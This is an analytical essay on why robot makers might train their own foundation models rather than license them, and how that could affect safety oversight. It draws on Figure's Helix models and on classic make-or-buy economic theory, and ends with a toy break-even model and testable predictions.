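# Robot makers that build their own foundation models, and what this does to safety oversight

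## What it means for a robot maker to build its own model

A robot maker is a firm that designs robots and sells or operates them. For decades these firms wrote control software by hand, usually for one machine doing one job. Many now use a foundation model instead, which is a neural network that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Some train their own model. Others pay a supplier for access to one, or download one whose trained parameters (its weights) are public and retrain it for their machines.

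Whether a robot maker builds its own model affects safety oversight as well as cost. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable general-purpose models, test their models for dangerous abilities and set contractual rules on what customers may use them for. A robot maker that runs a frontier lab's model is bound by those rules, but it may not be bound by any if it trains its own. It is unclear how many firms this affects and whether the loss matters much.

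Robot foundation models are numerous but still immature. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) scored 324 object-handling models against 149 criteria for factory use, with help from a language model and a check against expert judgement. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. The survey places foundation models on the fourth of five levels because engineers can adapt them to new tasks and machines with little extra work. At the first level, a robot replays fixed trajectories; at the second, it adjusts to sensor readings; at the third, a specialised controller solves one problem on one set of hardware. The fifth level, which has not yet been reached, is a system that needs only an instruction or a demonstration.

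Kube and colleagues also sort the models by output. A planning model turns images and a request into a series of sub-goals, a control model produces motor commands, and an integrated model does both. Two other terms are common in the field. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text or an internal representation of a scene. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and instructions and produces robot movements. Many VLAs contain a VLM, so "the robot's model" is often ambiguous.

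### How the layers of a robot's control system fit together

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has described its Helix models in enough detail for them to serve as an example. A network large enough to recognise a dishwasher takes over a tenth of a second to process an image, but a hand closing on a glass needs corrections far more often. *Helix*, announced in February 2025, therefore splits the work between two networks.

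System 2, the slower network, is a VLM with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. It takes the camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a request in ordinary language, and compresses what matters for the task into a list of numbers called a latent vector. System 1, with 80 million parameters, takes that vector and the same kinds of image and position data. It outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each update from System 2. Each network has its own graphics processor in the robot, so the control loop does not depend on an internet connection.

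Figure trained the two networks together on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robots remotely. A VLM labeled each recorded clip with a command that would have produced the action in it. During training, the error in System 1's movements passed back through System 1 into System 2, so the weights of System 2's VLM changed too. The latent vector is a code that the two networks learned jointly. Anyone replacing System 2's VLM would have to train the new one to produce the same code, or retrain System 1 to use a different code.

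Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes a new layer, System 0, beneath the existing two. This 10-million-parameter network handles balance and contact, using the state of the joints and the motion of the body to send commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments, to track over 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code. System 1 now also uses palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, and sets targets for every joint, including the legs. System 2 still interprets scenes and language, including requests such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". In Figure's demonstration video, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, taking 61 actions without human help. Figure chose the video for its launch, so it is weak evidence of reliability,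 but it does illustrate how the layers divide the work.

Accidents can start in any of these layers. A robot that pours bleach into a pan of soup may have moved flawlessly, with the fault in the layer that interprets the scene. Roboticists use the term semantic safety for avoiding acts that are physically feasible but harmful in context. A robot that topples onto a child may have interpreted the scene correctly but lost its balance. Preventing that accident is a matter of functional safety, the engineering discipline that keeps a machine safe when parts fail, for example through certified stops and force limits. A frontier lab's tests of a general-purpose model could be relevant to the bleach accident but have little relevance to the fall.

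### Four ways to obtain a layer

For each layer, a robot maker can access a supplier's model remotely, license weights that run on the robot, adapt an open-weight model, or train a model from scratch. These options differ in who holds the weights, who can change them and who can observe their use.

Under remote access, the weights stay on the supplier's computers and the robot sends its data there. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* describes such a model, last updated in July 2026. It takes text, images, video and audio and returns text, so it can plan and call other software but does not issue motor commands itself. The Decoder reports that Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, uses a feature of an earlier version to read instruments such as pressure gauges on inspection rounds.

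Fast layers are harder to rent this way, though Google DeepMind has done something similar. In the Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the vision-language-action model ran mainly in the cloud, and a decoder near the robot turned its output into movements. A supplier that hosts the model can log requests, alter the model, or cut a customer off.

Licensed weights run on the robot's own computer, under a contract with the supplier. Google DeepMind (2026) designed Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 to run locally, and estimates that fitting it to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples. The robot maker gains speed, and its robots can work without a connection. The supplier keeps its contractual rights but can no longer directly see what the robots do, unless the customer agrees to report back. One supplier may offer local weights for one layer and cloud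 access for another. SiliconANGLE reported that Google released ER 2 through its cloud services on the same day as On-Device 2.

A supplier can also train a custom model for a robot maker. When OpenAI and Figure became partners, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would build specialised models for Figure's robots, probably based on its GPT language models. Custom work makes the relationship more important, but the model still reaches the robot either by remote access or as weights, so it doesn't need a separate category.

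An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, subject to its licence. System 2 of the first Helix began as an open-weight VLM that another developer had trained on internet data, and Figure then trained it further on robot recordings. A model can pass through several organisations in this way. The startup Physical Intelligence built its VLA, π0, on PaliGemma, an open-weight VLM from Google, and researchers at Google DeepMind later retrained π0 on their own robot data to compare it with Gemini Robotics. Once a developer has published weights, it cannot recall the copies or watch how people use them, so the licence terms are its only remaining control.

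Training from scratch means starting from random numbers. Figure trained Helix 2.5, announced on 17 September 2026, this way. According to Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, Figure pretrained the model only on Index, its own dataset of human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 had started from a pretrained vision-language model. A Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, gives the same account and adds that Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training Helix.

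The results suggest that a robot maker can build robots that do some household work without using another company's base model. Figure tested the robots in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area from which it had collected no data. They tidied toys, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. With Index pretraining, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent. The same network without pretraining, given identical training on the chores, succeeded in 35, or 8 percent.

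That comparison measures Index against no pretraining. Concluding that robot makers can do without other people's models would require a comparison with an internet-trained VLM. 华尔街见闻 does report that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate to a Helix 02 policy with half the adaptation data. However, the older policy had learned from data collected where Figure tested it, so the two differed in more than their starting point. Figure also fine-tuned a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, so the trials presumably required little ability to interpret an unfamiliar request.

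The Gemini Robotics experiments suggest the opposite for language. The retrained π0 learned from the same robot data as Google's model but was built on the weaker PaliGemma. It approached the correct objects when they had appeared in training, but struggled with phrases such as "top black container" and failed on tasks with unseen objects and descriptions. The Google team thinks its stronger VLM explains much of the gap. That is plausible, but the explanation favors Google, and the two systems differed in other ways. If the team is right, the layer that carries language and general knowledge is the one a robot maker would find most expensive to build alone. It is also the layer that frontier labs know how to test.

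### What counts as vertical integration

A firm is vertically integrated when it owns two stages of production and the output of one is an input to the other. Here, the stages are building the model and building the robot it controls. A long contract or a joint research team is not integration, because each party keeps its own assets and can leave with them.

When Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, ended the partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, he said that to solve robot AI at scale, "you have to vertically integrate", and described Figure's models as "built entirely in-house" (The Decoder, *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI because LLMs are 'getting smarter yet more commoditized'*, 2025). Figure announced the first Helix later that month. Its vision-language model, which originated outside Figure, accounted for 7 billion of Helix's roughly 7.08 billion parameters, or about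 99 percent of the model by that crude measure.

Adcock's description had some basis, since Figure gathered the robot data, designed the movement policy, trained the two networks together and held the finished weights, and no outsider could switch the model off. But when someone asked for "the desert item" and the robot picked up a toy cactus, it very probably relied on associations from the VLM's original training, which Figure had not carried out. Pretraining, adaptation and the robot itself are therefore best considered separately. Figure owned the adaptation and the robot, but it did not own the pretraining until Helix 2.5.

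| Model | Starting point of the main network | What Figure trained | Data that Figure has described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix (2025) | Open-weight VLM from another developer | 80-million-parameter movement policy; further training of the VLM | About 500 hours of remotely operated robots |
| Helix 02 (2026) | Pretrained VLM, not named in the announcement | Whole-body movement policy; 10-million-parameter balance controller | Over 1,000 hours of human motion, for the balance controller |
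| Helix 2.5 (September 2026) | Random weights | A common base model, then one version for each of three chores | Index, plus recordings of the chores |

Robot makers also choose whether to collect their own training data or buy it. In *Introducing Index*, Figure says it first tried to buy data, but vendors could not meet its needs for volume, variety and quality, so it built its own collection system around a phone app. For *Project Go-Big*, Figure partnered with Brookfield, a property owner with more than 100,000 homes, to speed up the collection of pretraining data. Figure may therefore train a model from scratch and still depend on other firms for some of what goes into it.

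Ownership is less clear when a supplier holds shares in its customer. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was a major investor in Figure as well as its supplier. The two firms were still not integrated, because a minority shareholder does not own the business, and Figure's decision to drop OpenAI's models showed that it was independent. The stake may have given OpenAI information and some influence. Had it been large enough for OpenAI to choose Figure's management, OpenAI would in effect have owned both the model development and the robot making.

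If one parent company owns both a model developer and a robot maker outright, an economist would call the pair integrated, because the parent can settle disputes between them by instruction. A lawyer might treat them as supplier and customer, because they are separate legal entities that can sign a licence with each other and may have different duties under a statute. The economist's view is more useful for predicting who will build models, but the legal distinction matters when working out which rules apply.

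Building both a robot and its model weakens oversight only when the firm has no tests for the model or does not use them. OpenAI, a frontier lab, was rebuilding a robotics team in early 2025 and planned to develop hardware. If such a lab sold robots running its own model, it would be fully integrated, but the model could still go through the lab's usual tests, provided the lab applied them to its robot products.

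"In-house" therefore describes individual layers of a robot's software rather than the whole firm. One robot can combine a balance controller that its maker trained from scratch, a movement policy built on an adapted open-weight vision-language model, and a rented model, accessed over the internet, that plans the harder jobs. The firm could truthfully say either that it builds its own model or that it doesn't.

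### The argument in five premises

The concern that robot makers will slip out of safety oversight by building their own models rests on five claims:

1. Robot makers will build their own models.
2. Those models will be capable enough to need oversight.
3. Frontier labs' evaluations and usage policies reduce risk when their models run robots.
4. Models built in-house receive no equivalent.
5. The law does not fill the gap.

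If all of these hold, the move in-house removes capable models from checks that work and puts nothing in their place.

The prediction that robot makers will build their own models must specify which part of the robot's software they will build. A firm that trains only its own balance controller fits the prediction but doesn't strengthen the argument about safety oversight, because a frontier lab's tests would not have covered a balance controller anyway. The argument depends on who supplies the part that interprets scenes and language. With Helix 2.5, a robot maker took over the pretraining of its main model. Spot's maker buys at least some of this ability, since Spot uses Google's model to read gauges.

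Capability is hard to define for a robot. In a chatbot, the abilities that worry evaluators are mostly intellectual, such as helping someone make a weapon. By that measure, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters was far behind the frontier in 2025. But even a poor model can injure someone through misjudgement if it controls a strong robot, so a threshold designed for chatbots could pass a robot that deserves scrutiny. It could also flag a model whose robot cannot do the harm in question.

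The claim about frontier labs holds only if their checks change what robots do. A test of whether a model will help with weapons is almost useless for predicting whether a robot will hand a knife to a toddler. Some tests are designed for robots. SiliconANGLE reported that Google released ER 2 with ASIMOV-Agentic, a new benchmark for the safety of AI in physical machines. But a benchmark lowers risk only if the supplier acts on a bad score. If the labs' checks turn out to do little for robots, a robot maker loses little safety by going without them. There may still be a good case for overseeing robot models, but it would apply equally to models that robot makers rent.

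A robot maker may test more than it publishes, so outsiders cannot be sure that in-house models receive no equivalent safety testing. Park notes that in the Helix 2.5 trials, Figure stopped a run and scored it as a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety. This partly measures safety, but the interventions are not separated from other failures in the overall success rate, and the measure does not cover how the robot responds to a harmful request. When a robot maker adapts an open-weight VLM, the original developer may have tested the model before publishing it, but the robot maker has since changed the weights, so the earlier results may no longer hold.

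AI statutes place duties on those who develop or supply models, in some cases only when training used more than a certain amount of computation. Product safety law applies to the machine, regardless of who trained the network inside it. The argument holds only if some harms fall outside both.

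## Why a firm makes or buys its model: the economic theory

Since the 1930s, economists have developed several theories of why firms make some things themselves and buy others, each starting from a different cost. Most of these theories imply that a robot maker will build the model layers closest to its hardware. They differ on the layer that interprets scenes and language, which is the most important layer for safety oversight.

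### The cost of using a market

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase argued that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using a market is costly. A buyer has to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, whereas an employee agrees once to follow directions within certain limits. Economists now call these costs transaction costs, and include the cost of monitoring and enforcing a deal. A firm grows until organising one more activity internally costs as much as buying it from someone else. Coase expected internal costs to rise faster when a firm's activities are dissimilar, as training a neural network and machining gearboxes are.

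The longer a contract runs, the harder it is for the buyer to forecast its needs and specify them, so the two sides agree on general limits and leave the details for later. Coase thought this mattered more for services than for goods, whose main features the parties can state in advance. A robot model resembles a service in this respect, because the robot maker will want new skills, fixes for failures and a version for next year's robot hand, and it cannot list them all when it signs.

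*The Vertical Integration of Production* (Williamson, 1971) explains when contracting with a supplier becomes a serious problem. In a world without surprises, a single permanent contract does as well as a merger. Problems arise when the product is complex and keeps changing. Under a long contract, each side interprets the gaps to its own advantage, and the buyer may delay useful changes and bundle them together to disguise what they are worth. Short contracts allow more flexibility, but a supplier then hesitates to pay for specialised, long-lived equipment. The winner of the first contract also learns things that its competitors don't, which gives it an advantage in bidding for the renewal. A supplier that has spent two years fitting its model to one humanoid would have that kind of advantage. Common ownership avoids the dilemma because managers can settle disagreements by decision instead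 of haggling. Williamson still preferred buying wherever prices are competitive and deals cost little to make.

Disputes are worse when nobody can easily establish what went wrong. *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (Jayaraj, 2026) describes this problem in factories. Jayaraj runs hardware engineering at Four Growers, an agricultural robotics company, and the title refers to Meta's Llama language model, which other teams could reuse easily. When a robot starts to fail, the cause may be a shifted fixture or a worn gripper, while the model still produces exactly what it did during acceptance testing. The robot maker and the model supplier could then each blame the other. A firm that owns both the robot and the model has all the logs and no reason to dispute who is at fault.

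Response time is also hard to contract for. Jayaraj notes that a common industrial control loop runs about 1,000 times a second, which leaves about a millisecond for each correction. A supplier that hosts a model remotely can promise compensation for a late answer, but that doesn't prevent the robot from falling. The fast layers therefore have to run on the robot, though the robot maker can still license them.

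Coase noted that regulation can encourage firms to make things for themselves. A sales tax, for example, falls on market transactions but not on the same transactions inside a firm. Usage policies and supplier safety checks could have the same effect if they bind a robot maker only when it rents a model. Coase doubted that such regulation had brought firms into existence, though. A usage policy alone is similarly unlikely to persuade a robot maker to start training models, but it could tip a close decision.

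### Hold-up and a model tuned to one robot

An investment has high asset specificity if it would lose much of its value outside one trading relationship. Once a firm has made such an investment, its partner can demand better terms because the firm would lose much of that value by leaving, a problem economists call hold-up.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used a printing press to illustrate how one party to a contract can exploit the other's investment. The press costs its owner $5,500 a day, made up of $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in operating costs, and a publisher has agreed to pay that amount. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can therefore push the price down by almost $2,000 a day and the owner will still accept. The owner can also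 demand more, perhaps by alleging breakdowns, if the publisher has no other press available at short notice.

Both dangers exist in robotics. A supplier may spend heavily on fitting its model to one robot, and the robot maker may then insist on a lower fee. A robot maker may choose its cameras and onboard computer to suit one model, and the supplier may then raise its fee. In an invented example, a robot maker sells 10,000 robots a year and would have to spend $20 million to change suppliers. Its supplier could raise the fee by almost $2,000 per robot for a year before switching became worthwhile.

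It is uncertain how specific a tuned model is. Google DeepMind estimates that fitting its on-device model to a new robot takes fewer than 200 examples, which suggests that switching could be cheap. Jayaraj reports that the model Physical Intelligence has released needs more than 8 gigabytes of graphics memory to run and 70 to retrain fully. Neither requirement is large enough to tie a robot maker to a supplier.

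However, Jayaraj says most of the cost comes after the download, when engineers validate the model on the real machine and diagnose its failures. In one bench test, a small four-legged robot turned right cleanly but dragged its legs on the mirrored left turn. The code was symmetric, but the legs loaded the body differently. If Jayaraj is right, the specific investment is mainly in test results and fault records, and only partly in the weights. His evidence is an engineer's experience, and the piece includes no measurements of switching costs.

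Klein and colleagues thought firms could sometimes deal with hold-up without integrating, by writing long-term contracts or relying on reputation. A supplier will not exploit a customer for a one-time gain if the future profits it would lose are large enough. Reputation should work better for a supplier with many robot makers as customers than for one with a single large customer, because the other customers would hear about any mistreatment. It works badly when either side expects the relationship to end soon.

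A contract that protects one party can put the other at risk. In 1919, General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher could safely invest in metal stamping machines. To keep Fisher from overcharging, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent. Demand for closed bodies then grew far faster than either firm had expected. Klein and colleagues report that General Motors came to regard the price as too high, and that Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. The two firms merged in 1926. An exclusive model licence at a fixed fee could fail for similar reasons if robot sales grew unexpectedly fast.

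Their comparison of publishers is perhaps more useful for robots. Newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally did not, because books are less urgent and can be printed in another city. The same reasoning implies that a robot maker will own the balance and movement software, which must respond quickly and fits one body. The maker has less reason to own a model that plans a cleaning round, because that model can take several seconds and work with several kinds of robot.

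### Who should own the fleet data

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that these accounts explain why contracts between firms go wrong, but not why a merger would help. After a merger, the supplier's owner becomes an employee who is still self-interested. If integration always reduced transaction costs, it is hard to see what would stop firms from growing without limit.

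In Grossman and Hart's own theory, owning an asset means holding the "residual rights of control" over it, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves out. A contract can grant specific rights to others, but it can't cover everything. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

In the theory, the managers of two firms first each make an investment that no contract can specify, such as effort or careful design. Once circumstances become clear, they bargain over what to do. They reach an efficient agreement whoever owns the assets and split the gains equally, but the owner bargains from a stronger position. Each manager therefore chooses an investment by giving equal weight to its value under the agreement and its value if talks fail. A manager without control expects to do badly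 if talks fail and so invests too little, while the owner may invest too much. One firm should own everything when its investment matters far more than the other's. Separate ownership is better when both investments matter, because neither manager then neglects their part.

Grossman and Hart applied this to insurance. Some agents own their client list and can move the clients to another insurer, while others work from a list the company owns. Agents who own the list have more reason to look after clients for the long term, because the company can't spoil their future commissions by letting its products get worse. But the company has less reason to spend on advertising or training, since these agents may take their clients elsewhere.

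Fleet data, the recordings that robots make as they work, resembles the client list. It improves the model, and collecting it well takes effort. Jayaraj argues that the most useful records explain failures, including the state of the controller and the physical cause. Producing them takes a technician on site, and a robot maker has little reason to pay for that if the supplier can use the results to help the robot maker's competitors. If the robot maker keeps the data, the supplier has less reason to work hard on that robot, because the robot maker can take everything it has learned to another supplier.

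The comparison is imperfect because data can be copied. A contract could let the robot maker keep the recordings and let the supplier train on them for that customer only. The right to exclude others would still be in dispute, and it is hard to check what data a model was trained on. The factory where the robot works may also have rights to the data. Jayaraj notes that customer contracts often restrict use of the data, in which case neither the robot maker nor the supplier can freely use it.

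Ownership also matters less when the valuable asset is a person's knowledge or skill. In Grossman and Hart's example, a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may get no better service than before. A robot maker that buys a model start-up faces the same problem with the start-up's researchers.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds learning to the problem. In its model, a deployer (here, the robot maker) adapts one developer's foundation model in the first period and gets better at adapting it through use. A competing foundation model arrives in the second period. The original developer chooses its fee and how much technical information to publish. A merger between developer and deployer removes the fee, which encourages more adaptation and more learning. It also commits the merged firm to its own foundation model, even if the competing one would be cheaper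 to adapt. Integration makes the two firms and their users better off when experience with one foundation model is valuable enough, but can make them worse off when that experience has little value.

The result depends on how much of the experience carries over to another model. A robot maker's recordings and test equipment probably carry over, while its engineers' knowledge of one model's odd failures may not. Xu and colleagues also find that a developer may start with a low fee to build up this experience and keep the customer later, so a low first fee is poor evidence that renting will stay cheap.

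### A supplier that may become a rival

A model supplier sees what its customers do with the model and may decide to do it too. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, Teece asked why inventors so often lose out to other firms. The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973, but had left the business by the eighth year. Hospitals needed training and servicing, which General Electric could provide and EMI could not. General Electric also already sold medical equipment.

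Teece calls such things complementary assets. Some are generic and easy to rent. Others are cospecialised, meaning the asset and the invention depend on each other, as Mazda's rotary engine and its special repair shops did. Inventors can safely license an invention if it has strong legal protection and the assets it needs are generic and can be rented. If imitation is easy and the assets are specialised, the inventor should try to own them, or the profits will go to whoever does.

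A robot's model and its body are complementary assets, so this reasoning applies to both the model supplier and the robot maker. The robot maker has factories, service staff and access to customers' buildings. A model supplier that fears imitation has a reason to acquire these or to start making robots, and the robot maker has a reason to learn to train models before that happens. Teece warned that a partner may imitate the technology and become a better-placed competitor. A supplier that hosts a robot's model remotely receives the robot's images and requests, and perhaps data about its failures, which would be useful to anyone designing a rival robot.

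The worry that a model supplier will compete with its customers predates the current robots. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) cites Sam Altman's promise that OpenAI would not compete with its customers as a sign of discomfort in the market. OpenAI's later return to robotics gave Figure reason to worry about this too.

A supplier that competes with its customers can hurt them without raising its price. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, modelled a supplier that sells access to its model and also sells a finished product built on it. The supplier chooses the quality of service that each customer gets, such as speed or access to features. It gives its own product better service when

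α · m · s₀ · (1 − s₀ + s) > p · (change in ρ per unit of q).

The left side measures what the supplier gains by drawing customers to its own product. Here α is the share of product quality that comes from the model, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own product, s₀ is that product's market share and s is each rival's market share. The right side measures the fees the supplier loses when worse service drives rivals away. Here p is the access fee, q is the quality of service given to a rival, and ρ is the probability that the rival stays in business as a customer.

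The formula implies that a robot maker is safer when it can leave its supplier easily and when that supplier earns a lot from access fees and little from robots. Besanson's model has only one supplier, and he accepts that software for switching between models weakens the incentive to discriminate. Robots also differ from office software because a supplier cannot slow down weights that already run on the customer's machine, though it can withhold the next version. Besanson treats withholding a model as a separate mechanism, prompted by Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Even a restriction with good safety reasons may leave an excluded robot maker worried about depending on the supplier.

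Competition among robot makers can affect the profits of model suppliers that do not make robots themselves. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that tougher price competition leads a supplier's customers to use less data for fine-tuning, which can reduce the supplier's income from both fine-tuning and use of the model. It also finds that tougher competition on quality always raises the supplier's profit. A price war among robot makers might therefore hurt the firms that supply their models.

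### When specialist suppliers appear

Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, argued that integration depends on the size of the industry. Some of a firm's functions cost less per unit as output grows, so a specialist serving the whole industry could perform them more cheaply. A young industry is too small to support such specialists, so its firms make their own materials and equipment. Specialists take over as the industry grows, and the surviving firms have to take the work back when it declines. For example, cotton mills once built their own machinery in on-site workshops, and independent machine builders grew out of those workshops.

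Training a model is an extreme case of an activity whose unit cost falls with scale, because the training bill is the same whether 1,000 robots use the model or a million. Stigler's theory thus implies that robot makers will build models at first and buy them later. Robotics departs from this pattern in one respect, because frontier labs developed vision-language models for chatbots and office work, so specialists in these models existed before there was much of a robot industry. Specialists in movement are newer, but investors have backed them heavily. Jayaraj cites $1.4 billion for Skild AI, which is developing a model for many kinds of robot body.

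Later theorists found that Stigler's result holds only under certain conditions. In *Market size and vertical integration*, Elberfeld (2002) confirmed it for markets with free entry, but found that it needs qualifying when entry to the supplier's stage is restricted. This qualification matters here if only a few labs can afford to train the best models. In *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, de Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005) showed that coordination failures can prevent an industry from splitting into specialized firms even when the split would be efficient. For example, a specialist might wait for robot makers to commit while they wait for a specialist they can trust.

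Stigler thought monopoly pricing was a strong reason for buyers to integrate. When a German coal cartel raised its prices, steel companies and some cities acquired their own mines. If customers know how to do the work themselves, a specialist can't charge more than it would cost them to do it.

Suppliers of robot models have a second advantage of scale, because they can pool data from many customers. The size of this advantage depends on how well data from one robot helps another. Suppose, as an illustration, that a supplier has ten customers, each with 10,000 robots of a different body, and that data from a different body is a tenth as useful as data from the same body. For each customer, the pooled data is then as useful as data from 19,000 of its own robots. A robot maker with a fleet of 20,000 would have more useful data by itself. If customer contracts forbid pooling, the supplier has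 no data advantage. According to Jayaraj, Google DeepMind's Open X-Embodiment project found that training across robot bodies improves transfer in some settings, so data from other robots has some value, but how much is unsettled.

### Whether the model can be separated from the robot

Specialist firms need something they can sell separately. Engineers call a product modular when its parts meet at stable interfaces, so that one firm can improve a part without consulting the firms that make the rest. In an integrated design, changing one part means changing its neighbours. In *The vanishing hand*, Langlois (2003) argued that large integrated firms were a temporary episode in a longer trend towards specialisation, and that widespread vertical disintegration had begun to replace them by the late twentieth century. If Langlois is right, robot models should eventually become a separate industry,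 once their interfaces with the rest of the robot stabilise.

Interfaces are more settled in some places than others. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 communicates in text, so a robot maker could replace it with another planning model fairly easily. An outside supplier could not substitute its own model in the same way in Figure's Helix, whose networks are trained jointly. But those networks can pass each other details that a written instruction would lose, such as exactly where to grip a glass. If interfaces determine how firms divide the work, the division will probably fall just below the planning layer.

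Industries tend to settle such questions late. According to Teece, designs differ widely in an industry's early phase. Later, one design dominates and firms invest in specialised equipment to make it cheaply. Jayaraj considers it an open question which part of a robot's software will become reusable first. This suggests robotics is still in the early phase.

Two papers on business software describe options between making and buying. *Going Headless?* (2026) compares buying a finished AI product with assembling one from components, because AI agents change that choice most. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that AI has turned in-house development into a hybrid form, since a firm that writes its own application still depends on the vendor of the model behind it. A robot maker that adapts a licensed model depends on the model's vendor in the same way. One that adapts an open-weight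 model has more freedom but still relies on another developer for the next generation of the model.

### A toy model of the decision

The main forces fit into a simple inequality. A robot maker should build its own model if

N(f + h) > F + Ng.

N is the number of robots it sells each year, and f is the licence fee per robot. The letter h stands for the cost per robot of adapting the supplier's model and of hold-up. The supplier's model may be better than an in-house one, and g is the value of that difference per robot. F is the yearly cost of building, including the firm's own adaptation work. Rearranging gives the break-even number of robots:

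N* = F / (f + h − g).

The numbers in this example are invented. A firm that buys its model pays a fee of $2,000 per robot and another $1,000 per robot in adaptation and hold-up costs, but the bought model's higher quality is worth $500 per robot. Using an in-house model therefore saves $2,500 per robot. If building that model costs $100 million a year, the firm breaks even at 40,000 robots a year.

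| Case | F | f + h − g | Break-even, robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $100 million | $2,500 | 40,000 |
| Open weights cut the cost of building | $20 million | $2,500 | 8,000 |
| General models improve: g rises to $1,500 | $100 million | $1,500 | about 66,700 |
| General models improve further: g rises to $2,500 | $100 million | $500 | 200,000 |
| Open weights, and g at $1,500 | $20 million | $1,500 | about 13,300 |
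| g reaches $3,000 | $100 million | $0 | never worth building |

The break-even is proportional to F, so cutting the cost of building by four-fifths cuts the break-even by the same fraction. The break-even rises faster as g increases. Raising g from $500 to $1,500 adds about 27,000 robots, and the next $1,000 adds about 133,000. A moderate improvement in general-purpose models could therefore change little at first and then make building uneconomic for almost every robot maker. Open weights can also discourage building, because they give robot makers an alternative and may force suppliers to lower their fees. If the fee fell to $1,000 while F stayed at $100 million, the break-even would rise to about 66,700 robots.

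The baseline treats the fee as fixed, but a supplier can negotiate. A firm selling 100,000 robots a year would save $150 million a year by building its own model. The supplier could keep that firm's business by cutting the fee to $500 a robot, and would then collect $50 million a year instead of nothing. The highest fee a customer will accept is F/N + g − h, which is Stigler's limit on a specialist's price, adjusted for quality and for the trouble of dealing with a supplier. This falls to zero at 200,000 robots a year, and beyond that even a free licence would not keep the customer. Between 40,000 and 200,000 robots a year, the outcome depends on whether the supplier can credibly promise to keep its fee low. If it can't, the risk of a later fee increase gives the robot maker a reason to build that has little to do with engineering.

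Why a firm would build early is harder to explain. Suppose a firm expects to sell 1,000 robots in the first year, then 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000. Building from the start would cost $400 million over four years and save about $528 million. Renting for two years and building only in the last two would leave the firm about $172 million better off than building from the start, ignoring interest. An early start makes sense only if it brings something that the firm can't get later, such as experience, data or freedom from switching costs. A small robot maker that trains its own large model may be counting on such a benefit, or it may have investors who like the idea.

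The break-even point also differs between layers of the robot's software. Jayaraj describes a whole-body control model from the robot maker Agility Robotics that has fewer than a million parameters and took several days to train. If such a controller cost $2 million a year to develop and saved $500 per robot, the firm would break even at only 4,000 robots. Scene interpretation has a much higher development cost (F), and frontier labs have a larger lead in it.

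### Where the theories disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over rapid technical change. Williamson argued that it favors integration because contracts can't keep up. Teece concluded nearly the opposite, observing that a single company rarely has all the expertise it needs when technology is moving fast. The answer probably depends on what is changing. If every new hand or sensor requires a new model, it helps to have the same management for the robot and the model. If models improve for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as better understanding of language, the robot maker gains more from being free to switch models.

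Whether robot makers build their own models may depend more on how concentrated the industry becomes than on how large it grows. Stigler expected a growing industry to hand work over to specialists, whereas under the toy model's break-even formula, a firm that sells more robots is more likely to build. Both can be true because Stigler was describing the size of the industry and the formula uses the size of the firm. If an industry sells a million robots a year, then at the baseline figures none of its firms would build if there were 100 selling 10,000 each, but all of them would if there were five selling 200,000 each.

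Klein and colleagues assumed that the cost of operating in-house does not rise as assets become more specialized to one trading relationship, so greater specialization leads to more integration. Grossman and Hart argued that common ownership always has a cost, because whoever gives up control has less reason to invest. Grossman and Hart's theory is the better guide for scene interpretation, where the supplier's investment is very large and few robot makers could match it. For balance and movement, where the robot maker's own work matters more, the two theories lead to the same conclusion.

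### Predictions to test

The following predictions are specific enough to be wrong:

- **Layers:** Robot makers will build balance and movement software before they build the layer for scenes and language. Firms that rent their movement software while training their own language layer would count against this.
- **Volume:** Firms that pretrain their own main model will sell, or credibly expect to sell, far more robots than firms that rent.
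- **Open weights:** Cheaper and better open-weight models will lead more firms to adapt a model, and few to train one from scratch.
- **Rivalry:** Robot makers will be quicker to leave a supplier that makes robots or backs a competitor than one that does neither.
- **Data rights:** Robot makers with large fleets will insist on keeping their data, and will build if suppliers refuse.
- **General models:** If general-purpose models keep improving faster than in-house ones at controlling robots, some firms that build will go back to renting.
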